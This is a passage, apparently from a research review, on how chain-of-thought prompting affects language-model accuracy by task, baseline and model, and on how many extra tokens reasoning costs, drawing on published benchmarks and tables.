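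The requested baseline suits a company that will ask its model for short answers, but the result depends on how the request is phrased. Ariel and colleagues tried four phrasings on GSM8K. Depending on the phrasing, requested answers were on average 6.8 to 17.8 points more accurate than forced answers, whose accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%.

Forced answers are more stable, but forcing can change a model's behaviour in other ways. On MATH-500, one Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers forced an answer by beginning its reply. Only 4% of its requested answers were long. The cause of the difference is unclear, but removing reasoning can't explain it, since that should lower the score.

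Other models do badly for reasons of format. When Lei and colleagues began the answers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, nearly a third of its replies had no usable answer in the box that they had opened for it. Some models also squeeze their working into the box. Qwen3 235B completed one GSM8K answer as "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160", which is a short chain of thought in the space meant for a number. (Lei and colleagues let the replies run on, whereas the 16-token limit that Ariel and colleagues used would cut off all but the shortest sums.)

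Suppose a company can use chain-of-thought prompting on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If it asks its models for short answers in practice but picks them by their gains over forced answers, the chosen models gain an average of 13.1 points less on MATH-500 and 8.8 points less on GSM8K than if it had picked by gains over requested answers. Multiplying each gain over forced answers by 1 − *w* avoids most of this loss on maths. Estimating *w* requires only the lengths of the requested answers, and 50 questions were enough to estimate it well.

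The correction didn't help on HotpotQA, where length is a poor sign of reasoning because many correct answers are long names. A company that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can instead use each baseline for half of its trial questions. On GSM8K, this reduced the loss in the worse of the two cases from 2.8 to 1.8 points per chosen model.

### Science questions and consistency

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested commercial models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt, which also shows how consistent the answers are. Five of the models weren't reasoning models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All five are now old, and their developers haven't published their sizes, so the results can't be sorted by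 parameter count.

The prompt "Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of these models compared with a request to answer directly. The gain was largest for Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 11.7. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Replies took 35% to 600% longer.

(Meincke and colleagues write these changes with a per cent sign, but they are almost certainly percentage points. The changes they report in the number of questions passing a fixed threshold, such as 10.1 and 17.2, match whole numbers of questions out of 198, in this case 20 and 34.)

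Some models became less consistent even as their average improved. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions that each model got right all 25 times. With chain-of-thought prompting, this share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and didn't change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other three models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the largest average gain. The largest drop was 17.2 points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

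The two results are compatible because 25 correct answers in a row is a strict test. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time will get it right on all 25 tries only 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). If written steps make the model likely to solve many questions it almost always got wrong, but slightly less reliable on a few it always got right, average accuracy rises while the number of questions it gets right all 25 times falls. Answers probably vary more because a chain of thought involves many random token choices, any of which can change the reasoning that follows. This matters to anyone who needs a question answered correctly every time.

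### Why published claims conflict

Meincke and colleagues also asked the questions without saying how to answer. Many models wrote out some reasoning anyway, and adding "Think step by step" had little effect on those models. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought prompting is most useful for older or smaller models that don't reason by default. Wei and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that it helps only the largest models.

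Both can be right about the models they tested, but they disagree partly because they used different baselines. Wei and colleagues' prompts for direct answers included examples that gave only the answer. Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, so this baseline is close to forcing direct answers. Meincke and colleagues simply asked for them. The 2022 models rarely wrote out steps unless prompted, but many current models do so unprompted, so the same request now produces a different baseline.

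The choice of baseline can even determine whether an effect is positive or negative. On GSM8K, adding five examples with bare answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points compared with letting the models write freely, because the examples stopped them from reasoning. When the models were forced to give only an answer both with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

In a high-school research paper, *The Effects of Chain-of-Thought Prompting on the Performance of Moderate-sized LLMs*, Min (2026) tested three models on problems from the AMC 12, an American mathematics competition, and found that some chain-of-thought prompts helped and others hurt. Because the baseline gave the models only the question and left them free to reason, these results don't measure gains over direct answers.

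### Prompting a model that already reasons

Adding "Think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt should make little difference, because the model usually produces a long chain of thought either way.

Meincke and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on GPQA Diamond. The prompt raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and replies took 20% to 80% longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less consistent, with the share of questions it got right all 25 times falling by 13.1 points.

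Newer tests found similar results. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting methods on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For eight models running without a reasoning mode, chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7%. Four other ways of asking for reasoning, such as telling the model to plan first, gave gains of 3.9 to 4.7 points, too close together to tell apart. For four open reasoning models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, chain-of-thought prompting changed the average by at most half a point, which could easily be chance.

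Turning on the reasoning mode can matter much more. Preet and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.1. They checked that neither model used hidden reasoning tokens with the mode off, but a model can still reason in its visible reply. Some of the gap may come from differences in how often the two models did this.

In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok 4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. With reasoning on, adding "Solve this step by step" changed accuracy by 0, −5.2, −7.7 and +7.7 points at the four temperatures. They suggest that the best prompt depends on the temperature, but each difference is at most three problems, and they ran each problem only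 once per setting. Across all four temperatures, the model solved 85 of 156 problems with the instruction and 87 without it.

The reasoning mode affected accuracy far more than the prompt's wording did. Across both prompts and all temperatures, Grok 4.1 solved 55% of the problems with the mode on and 7% with it off.

A reasoning mode can also do better than chain-of-thought prompting in the same model. Ariel and colleagues compared the two in eight models. On MATH-500, Qwen3 14B scored 34.5% with forced answers, 87.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 97.5% in its reasoning mode. The other three Qwen3 models improved by similar amounts. Three newer Qwen models did worse in reasoning mode than with the prompt, largely because between a quarter and two-fifths of their replies reached the 30,720-token limit before finishing.

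None of these tests includes the newest flagship models, such as GPT-6 Astra. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. Researchers therefore can't measure those models' gain over a true direct answer by changing a setting. They have to ask for a direct answer or write the start of one themselves, and the measured gain will depend on which method they use.

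## Which tasks gain and which lose

Chain-of-thought prompting raises accuracy most on maths, and less on logic and other problems with exact rules. It adds little on most questions about knowledge or common sense. It tends to lower accuracy when a model has to infer a hidden rule from examples or recognise something hard to put into words. The main evidence for this pattern comes from models released by 2024, but results from newer models are mostly consistent with it.

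### 1,218 published comparisons

Sprague and colleagues started with all 4,642 papers from three research conferences held in 2024. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 reported accuracy with and without it for the same model and dataset. The 110 papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper used several prompts, Sprague and colleagues took the best one with chain of thought and the best one without. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by the kind of reasoning involved, without considering the results.

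Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Symbolic tasks here are ones that a program could solve by manipulating symbols, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. Across the other categories, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without it.

Several of the exceptions involve calculation. BIG-Bench Hard, which was classed as a mixed dataset, gained the most outside the three leading categories. One of its tasks, Navigate, mainly requires the model to count steps, although it looks like a test of spatial reasoning. The large gain on a private dataset for rating dialogues is harder to explain, because papers on the similar task of scoring essays found no improvement.

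Published comparisons may overstate the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, since researchers have more reason to report a method that worked. They also mix models and prompts from many laboratories. Sprague and colleagues therefore also ran their own tests.

### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

The study tested 14 models on the same 20 datasets, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows average accuracy for all 14, then the gains for two pairs of models that differ mainly in size. "Soft reasoning" means questions in everyday language that require more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries and questions from a law-school admission test.

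| Type of task | Direct answers | Chain of thought | Gain (points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 | +31.8 | +30.0 | +37.6 | +34.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 | +16.8 | +11.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 | +4.0 | +3.2 | +6.1 | +6.0 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 | +1.2 | +3.8 | −5.0 | +0.9 |
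| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2.1 | +2.0 |

The type of task affected the gain far more than model size did. In all four models, the gain on maths exceeded the gain on common sense by about 30 points or more, whereas the small and larger model of a pair never differed by more than 6 points on the same type of task. Soft reasoning is the only type on which the larger model gained more in both pairs. More than half of Qwen 2 7B's loss on soft reasoning comes from a single benchmark of free-form answers. Size had a clearer effect on one set of story puzzles about where objects are, on which the two larger models gained 22 and 16 points and the two small ones gained 2 points or less.

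The direct answers in these tests began, on average, within about 60 characters of the start of the reply, so hidden reasoning probably didn't shrink the gains much.

Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where GPT-3 did worse with chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, still fell slightly, by an average of 1.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, 6.4 points, but the software could not find an answer in nearly 9% of its step-by-step replies.

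One of the four sets of maths problems, GPQA, probably shouldn't count. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on it in both conditions, too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show a gain. Without GPQA, the average gain on maths rises to about 37 points. Meincke and colleagues did find gains on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, some with the same models.

### The equals sign

MMLU mostly tests knowledge, yet chain-of-thought prompting raised every model's accuracy on it. To find out why, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of each question and its stepwise reply to predict whether the steps would help. Checking only whether the question or reply contained an equals sign worked as well as the whole classifier.

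Chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MMLU by 1.9 points, and 1.8 of those points came from the 11% of questions with an equals sign. That is a gain of about 17 points on those questions and 0.1 on the rest.

Sprague and colleagues report that as much as 95% of the gain came from such questions, but Llama 3.1 70B is near the top of the range. The share was 58% for GPT-4o and 62% for the median model. It was lowest for Llama 2 7B (10%) and Mistral 7B (29%), presumably because these weak models solved few maths problems even with written steps. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more calculation, the median share was 89%.

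The equals sign is more useful for explaining a gain than for predicting one, because it often appears only in the reply. A user would have to let the model write out the steps before knowing whether they were likely to help.

### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves planning, or turning the text into a set of operations, and execution, or carrying them out. One GSM8K question starts with Courtney saying there were 48 people and Kelly saying Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and execution gives 40.

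Sprague and colleagues separated the two by comparing five conditions, all with exemplars:

1. The model answers directly.
2. The model uses ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.
3. The model writes a plan, then gives the answer at once. The plan is a Python program for maths and a list of formal statements for logic.
4. The model writes a plan, then works through it in steps.
5. The model writes a plan, and other software executes it. This is a Python interpreter for maths and Z3, an automated theorem prover, for logic.

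The table below shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems, and the ContextHub column covers only the simplest deductive problems in that set.

| Condition | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1% | 4.4% | 23.0% | 59.6% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 19.6% | 5.5% | 55.8% | 54.2% |
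| Plan, then steps | 78.7% | 32.4% | 64.8% | 55.7% |
| Chain of thought | 86.4% | 32.4% | 73.0% | 56.7% |
| Plan, then solver | 80.3% | 57.9% | 84.2% | 54.2% |

On GSM8K, writing only a plan before answering did not improve accuracy. The plans were mostly good, since running them in Python gave the right answer about 80% of the time. When the model had to answer straight after writing its plan, it was right only 20% of the time, because it still had to do all the arithmetic in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Most of the gain on maths therefore comes from writing down the intermediate values.

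ContextHub seems to contradict this, because Llama 3.1 8B more than doubled its score there with a plan alone. But its score when answering directly was well below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so the plan may have corrected a flaw in how it answered. The 70B Llama scored 50.0% when answering directly, only 53.5% with a plan, and 65.5% when it also worked through the plan.

A solver does better than written steps when the operations are easy to specify but hard to carry out. For example, a Python interpreter can compute the product of two seven-digit numbers exactly, while a language model has to predict its digits. On GSM8K-Hard, all four models in this experiment scored 18 to 26 points higher with Python than with chain-of-thought prompting. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also argues for handing long calculations to tools, and attributes the model's errors to limited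 attention capacity rather than the difficulty of individual steps.

The advantage disappears when the sums are easy or the plan is hard to formalise. Three of the four models did better on ordinary GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than with Python. On FOLIO, between 17% and 47% of the formal plans failed to run, and Sprague and colleagues used a random guess as the answer in each of those cases.

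### Whether the pattern has lasted

The most obvious objection to these results is the age of the models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best available in 2024 but are far behind current ones. A newer model that reasons well about everyday situations might gain from chain-of-thought prompting on tasks where older models didn't.

The 2026 comparison by Ariel and colleagues partly tests Sprague and colleagues' claim, using newer models and a stricter baseline. Its median gains were largest on maths, smaller on BIG-Bench Hard and close to zero on HotpotQA's factual questions, the order expected from that claim. But a single factual benchmark is weak support for a claim about everything outside maths and logic.

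Models may also have seen some of the benchmarks in training. They could then give memorised answers without working through any steps, which would raise accuracy with direct answers and make the gain look smaller. Sprague and colleagues reply that they included small models and recent datasets, for which memorisation is less likely. Having little room to improve could also explain small gains, but only on some datasets. Most of the models already scored over 90% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but they had plenty of room to improve on CommonsenseQA.

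### Tasks on which thinking aloud hurts people

Psychologists have found that people do worse at some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In a classic experiment, people who described a face were then worse at recognising it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether writing out steps also hurts models on six such tasks, and found large losses in accuracy on three of them.

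In the grammar task, the model is given 15 letter strings that follow hidden rules and must judge whether a new string follows the same rules. In the face task, it is given a picture of a person and must find the same person in a set of five other pictures, all showing people who fit the same verbal description.

| Model | Grammar, direct | Grammar, chain of thought | Faces, direct | Faces, chain of thought |
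|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | not tested | not tested |

The remaining task with a large loss was learning labels that have exceptions. On each pass through a list of ten vehicles, the model guessed which of two groups each vehicle belonged to and saw the correct answer after each guess. One feature predicted the group for eight of them, and each vehicle had a unique number plate. With direct answers, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to label the whole list correctly. With chain-of-thought prompting, it needed 12.5 and often hadn't succeeded when the test ended after 15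 passes.

With written steps, GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving at 80%, which is what the imperfect rule would give. Liu and colleagues think the steps drew the model towards a simple general rule and away from the correct labels earlier in the conversation. When they told it to match number plates, chain-of-thought prompting did as well as direct answers, so the lower accuracy came from what the model wrote in its steps. For faces and grammars, they suggest that the details that matter are hard to put into words.

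The parallel with people is only a rough guide, because the other three tasks showed no consistent loss. In one, the model judges whether two statements contradict each other, and writing out steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 53% to 94% on one set of statements. Unlike the people in the original experiment, models have been trained on a great deal of formal logic. Writing out steps also mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. People struggle to remember the features, but a model can reread them and add up their value.

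### Inferring a rule from examples

The grammar task belongs to a wider group in which the model has to discover the rule as well as apply it. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine such datasets. For each question, the model saw several inputs with their outputs and had to give the output for a new input. The questions used grids of coloured cells, lists of numbers or commands in an artificial language.

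Direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate on average than chain-of-thought answers, and the relative loss from chain-of-thought was largest on the grids. These tasks are as symbolic as any that Sprague and colleagues tested, and a program could solve each one if given the rule. Written steps therefore help on tasks with exact rules only if the model knows the rules or can find them.

Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations for why written reasoning steps can lower accuracy. One is that the steps put distance between the examples and the answer. When models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a large number before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Moving the steps in front of the examples recovered part of the loss. But on two datasets the irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, so distance can't be the whole cause.

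The other explanation is that models write the wrong rule. They applied the correct rule fairly well when it was given to them, but they were worse at finding it. On one of the language datasets, models found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet got 16.7% of the answers right with chain-of-thought prompting. Many of the right answers must have come from a pattern the model had picked up but not written out.

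In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models records of play from games with altered rules and asked them to state the rules. In chess, for instance, a piece might move in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one altered chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o scored 55% to 65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%.

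This is weaker evidence about the effect of written steps because it compares different models. Two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, one of the models they were compared with. GPT-4o also judged all the answers, including its own.

The errors are still informative. Jin and colleagues describe a chain as a series of corrections to the model's current belief:

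Error after a step = (1 − γα) × error before it − γ × noise

Here γ is how far the step shifts the belief, and α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the actual problem. With γ = 0.4, a step removes 20% of the error, before noise, if α = 0.5 and adds 20% if α = −0.5. The most common fault in the chains examined was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as the suits of cards. It made up 40% to 61% of the errors, depending on the game and the model. Accuracy on the altered rules improved when the models had a fixed outline, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens.

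### Whether larger and newer models still lose

Larger models don't reliably lose less accuracy when chain-of-thought prompting hurts performance. On the grammar task, Llama 3.1 70B lost 8.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.0, though the smaller model was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall. On the datasets that Zheng and colleagues used, smaller models lost more, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sometimes did equally well with and without chain-of-thought.

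Models trained to reason at length still had this problem in these experiments. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of the grammar questions, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. The two are different models, so the reasoning steps may not explain the whole gap. Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning models used about 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models answering directly, and did no better.

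More recent results are also mixed. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions about common sense, reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intends but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models failed more often on questions about other people's beliefs when they deliberated for longer. This may be because harder questions produced longer replies, but limiting the length reduced failures.

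### A rule for new tasks

Chain-of-thought prompting is worth trying if a careful person could solve the task by writing down intermediate results, each derived from earlier ones by a known method. If the method is easy to program and the calculations are heavy, the model should write a program for a computer to run. If the answer depends on remembering a fact or making a single judgement, a direct answer will usually do as well. If the task is to spot an unstated pattern or match things by appearance, written steps are more likely to hurt. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) uses a theory of decision-making to reach a similar rule, which is to reason for longer when the intermediate inferences are reliable and otherwise commit early.

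The rule is a first guess to test on real questions. It is better to ask each question several times, because step-by-step reasoning can make a model less consistent on easy questions even when its average accuracy improves.

Chain-of-thought prompting helps little when the method is clear but the model can't follow it. One part of the law-school admission test asks for a schedule that satisfies a list of conditions, a task well suited to written steps. Yet the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested gained only 2 points on it on average, and none scored above 39%. The average gain on StrategyQA was larger, about 4 points, even though its steps consist mainly of recalling facts.

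Chain-of-thought prompting can help one model and hurt another on the same task. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) asked models to choose between two French translations that differed in a pronoun. For example, "it" has to be "la" if an earlier sentence translated "river" as the feminine "rivière", but "le" if that sentence used the masculine "fleuve". The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to find the word the pronoun refers to. With this prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 92% to 97%, while GPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%.

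## How many tokens reasoning adds and how accuracy varies with length

On maths questions that suit it, chain-of-thought prompting typically adds a few hundred output tokens per question, or very roughly 1,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. On questions where written steps help little, that second figure can be nearly twenty times higher, or the extra tokens may not improve accuracy at all. Accuracy rises steeply over the first couple of hundred tokens and then levels off. The longest replies are often the least accurate, probably in large part because models write most when a question is hard or an attempt is going badly.

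### Extra tokens per additional correct answer

Written out in full, the price of a gain is:

Extra tokens per additional correct answer = (tokens with chain of thought − tokens with direct answers) ÷ (correct with chain of thought − correct with direct answers)

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) reports all four quantities for seven models. The benchmark has 200 four-option questions about water chemistry. Each asks for a number that geochemists would normally get from a simulation program called PHREEQC, but in these runs the models had to answer without it.

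When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,600 tokens in total and got 74 questions right (37%). With chain-of-thought prompting, it wrote 225,396 tokens and got 86 right (43%). The 12 additional correct answers took 223,796 more tokens, or about 18,650 each.

| Model | Tokens per question, direct | Tokens per question, chain of thought | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain of thought | Extra tokens per additional correct answer |
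|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 278 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 3,400 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 388 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 5,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 1,127 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 18,650 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19,822 | 25,904 | 38.5% | 40.5% | 304,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 293 | 39.0% | 35.0% | accuracy fell |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 528 | 1,049 | 42.0% | 38.0% | accuracy fell |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16,154 | 28,017 | 36.5% | 27.5% | accuracy fell |

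Claude Opus 4.6 and the two Gemini models had built-in thinking turned on even in the direct condition, and their thinking tokens counted as output. Their rows therefore show the effect of adding a chain-of-thought prompt to models that were already reasoning. With the prompt, Opus produced twice as much output and answered eight fewer questions correctly.

These questions show chain-of-thought prompting at its worst, since the calculations are too heavy to do in writing. When Zhang and colleagues let Sonnet run the simulator, it scored 84%. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, used 500 maths questions from MMLU-Pro, and their figures give much lower prices:

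| Model | Extra tokens per question | Gain (points) | Extra tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 277 | 38.6 | 720 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 317 | 32.6 | 970 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 42.6 | 1,170 |
| GPT-4o | 576 | 39.0 | 1,480 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 531 | 31.8 | 1,670 |

Easier problems can require even fewer extra tokens. Llama 3.1 8B gained 76 points on GSM8K with fewer than 180 extra tokens per question, or under 240 for each additional correct answer.

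Token counts alone don't show how much a run costs, however, because prices vary enormously between models. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a test of AI agents on 50 tasks, GLM-5.3-flash wrote 1.5 times as much output as Claude Opus 5, but its run cost $2 and Claude's cost $50. Token ratios are most useful for comparing two ways of prompting the same model.

### How uncertain the ratios are

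Sonnet's gain of 12 questions out of 200 is small. Zhang and colleagues give 95% intervals of 30.6% to 43.9% for its direct answers and 36.3% to 49.9% for its chain-of-thought answers, which overlap considerably. Assuming the scores are independent, Sonnet gains 6 ± 9.6 points, GPT-5.4 gains 8 ± 9.0, and Opus loses 4 ± 9.6, so none of the three changes is clearly different from zero.

Because the models answered the same questions in both conditions, a more sensitive test is possible, using only the questions on which the result changed. Sonnet's net improvement of 12 questions would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if fewer than 38 results had changed in total, for example 24 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. But the 200 questions come from only 21 simulated scenarios, so they provide less independent information than 200 unrelated questions would.

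The number of tokens per additional correct answer is even more uncertain than the accuracy gain used to calculate it. If Sonnet's true gain were at the top of its range, the figure would be about 7,200, but it grows without limit as the true gain approaches zero. Sonnet added about four times as many tokens per question as GPT-5.4 did, and this difference is much better established. It is unknown whether Sonnet also gained less accuracy per added token than GPT-5.4.

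### Output length by model size

Larger models don't consistently write longer or shorter chains. When Lee, Che and Peng asked for step-by-step answers, the average lengths for GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini were within 16% of each other on all three of their maths benchmarks, as were those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Length varied more between developers, with GPT-4o writing 33% to 81% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the benchmark.

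*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by testing models on games. Qwen3 and Mistral models often wrote twice as many tokens as GPT-4o on the same input, and output length depended more on a model's style than on its size. Models that wrote more tended to win less often, with a correlation of about −0.28 between tokens and win rate across 88 combinations of model and game.

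Other papers disagree about whether weaker models write more. In *ListQA* (2026), where the answers are lists of facts, weaker models tended to give longer and less precise replies. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) reports that, on questions about images, moving from 4 to 8 billion parameters or from 8 to 32 billion often reduced the median number of tokens. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives individual examples, not averages, in which the larger model wrote more: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote far more than one with 8 billion to compute a factorial, and GPT-4o used 8.7 times as many tokens as GPT-4o mini for some basic arithmetic. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) argues that larger models need larger token budgets, but it bases this on a comparison of models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which are too close in size to test the claim well.

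The task probably explains some of the disagreement. When a problem is easy for both models, the length of each reply depends mostly on training, and the larger model may have learned to write more. When the problem is hard, the weaker model is more likely to go off track and keep writing. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, averaged about 1,100 words per reply, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions averaged about 1,600. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking averaged about 2,900, so training clearly matters too.

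The trend in length with model size is just as mixed for replies that should contain only the answer. Ariel and colleagues found that larger Llama models gave long replies more often on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, but less often on MATH-500 and HotpotQA.

A small model cannot always make up for its size by writing more. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images and found that small models with long reasoning did worse and took longer than larger models with short answers.

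### One curve for many prompts

Lee, Che and Peng tried 31 prompts on each model, most of them designed to shorten its reasoning. Some set limits on words, letters or steps. Others asked for bullet points, for no spaces or for Chinese. Here are six of GPT-4o's results on the MMLU-Pro maths questions:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 9 | 41.8% |
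| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 78.8% |
| Only use numbers or equations | 221 | 79.4% |
| Abbreviate words as much as possible | 275 | 74.2% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80.4% |
| Think step by step | 585 | 80.8% |

When Lee, Che and Peng plotted accuracy against chain length, nearly all the prompts fell close to a single curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. They concluded that a chain's length matters much more than its form. The fit is only approximate. Abbreviating words took more tokens than dropping grammar but was 4.6 points less accurate. More prompts also fell below the curve for Llama 3.3 70B on harder problems. They tested only maths problems.

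GPT-4o's average of 1,480 extra tokens per additional correct answer combines two very different ranges. Increasing the output from 9 tokens to 189 raised accuracy by 37 points, which works out to about 490 tokens per additional correct answer. Going from 189 to 585 added only 2 points, at about 19,800 tokens per additional correct answer. Two points on 500 questions is ten questions, so even that small improvement could be chance. We can therefore use the average to judge whether chain-of-thought prompting is worth the extra tokens, but not whether a longer chain is.

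### A minimum number of tokens for each question

To explain the curve, Lee, Che and Peng looked at one question at a time. On a sample MATH-500 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded with nearly every prompt that led it to write more than about 53 tokens and failed with nearly every prompt that led it to write fewer. Only two of the 31 prompts broke the pattern. They call this minimum the question's token complexity, and write it τ. For a given model and question, the hypothesis is:

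The answer is correct if and only if the reply has at least τ tokens.

The minimum reply length needed for a correct answer varies across the questions in a benchmark. As replies get longer, they reach the minimum for more questions, so accuracy rises smoothly. The curve flattens when the remaining questions need very long replies or are beyond the model at any length.

With the best threshold for each question, the rule classified 90% to 97% of the replies correctly. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because Lee, Che and Peng chose each threshold using the same 31 replies they tested it on. Also, if a model answers a question correctly with 29 of the 31 prompts, the rule would score at least 94% on that question even if length were unrelated to correctness. The rule is still a useful rough description, at least for strong models on moderately difficult maths.

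Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in the minimum number of tokens they need. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 95%, but the average minimum was 18 tokens for Sonnet and 42 for Haiku. Both wrote about 200 tokens when asked to think step by step, so most of those tokens were unnecessary.

Taken literally, the hypothesis implies that extra tokens never reduce accuracy. But the 31 prompts mostly shortened the replies, so they provide little evidence about chains much longer than usual.

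### Why accuracy can fall with length

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances for error. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this trade-off as a formula similar to the pⁿ model, except that the reliability of each step depends on how much work the step has to do.

Their example is adding up a row of numbers. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 contains six additions. A model can do one addition in each of six steps, or three in each of two. At every step it must also copy out the rest of the sum correctly. If the problem has T additions and the model takes N steps, its accuracy is:

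A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]^N

The first factor in the brackets is the chance of setting up the next step correctly, which falls as the whole problem gets longer. The second is the chance of getting that step's answer right, which falls as the step includes more additions. M represents the model's ability and is the number of additions at which a step would always fail. C describes the longest problems that the model's training prepared it for, and α is a constant that doesn't depend on N.

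Suppose that T is 24, C is 2,400 and α is 1. For a weaker model with M = 24 and a stronger one with M = 48, the formula gives:

| Steps | Additions per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 12 | 25% | 55% |
| 4 | 6 | 30% | 56% |
| 8 | 3 | 32% | 55% |
| 24 | 1 | 28% | 47% |

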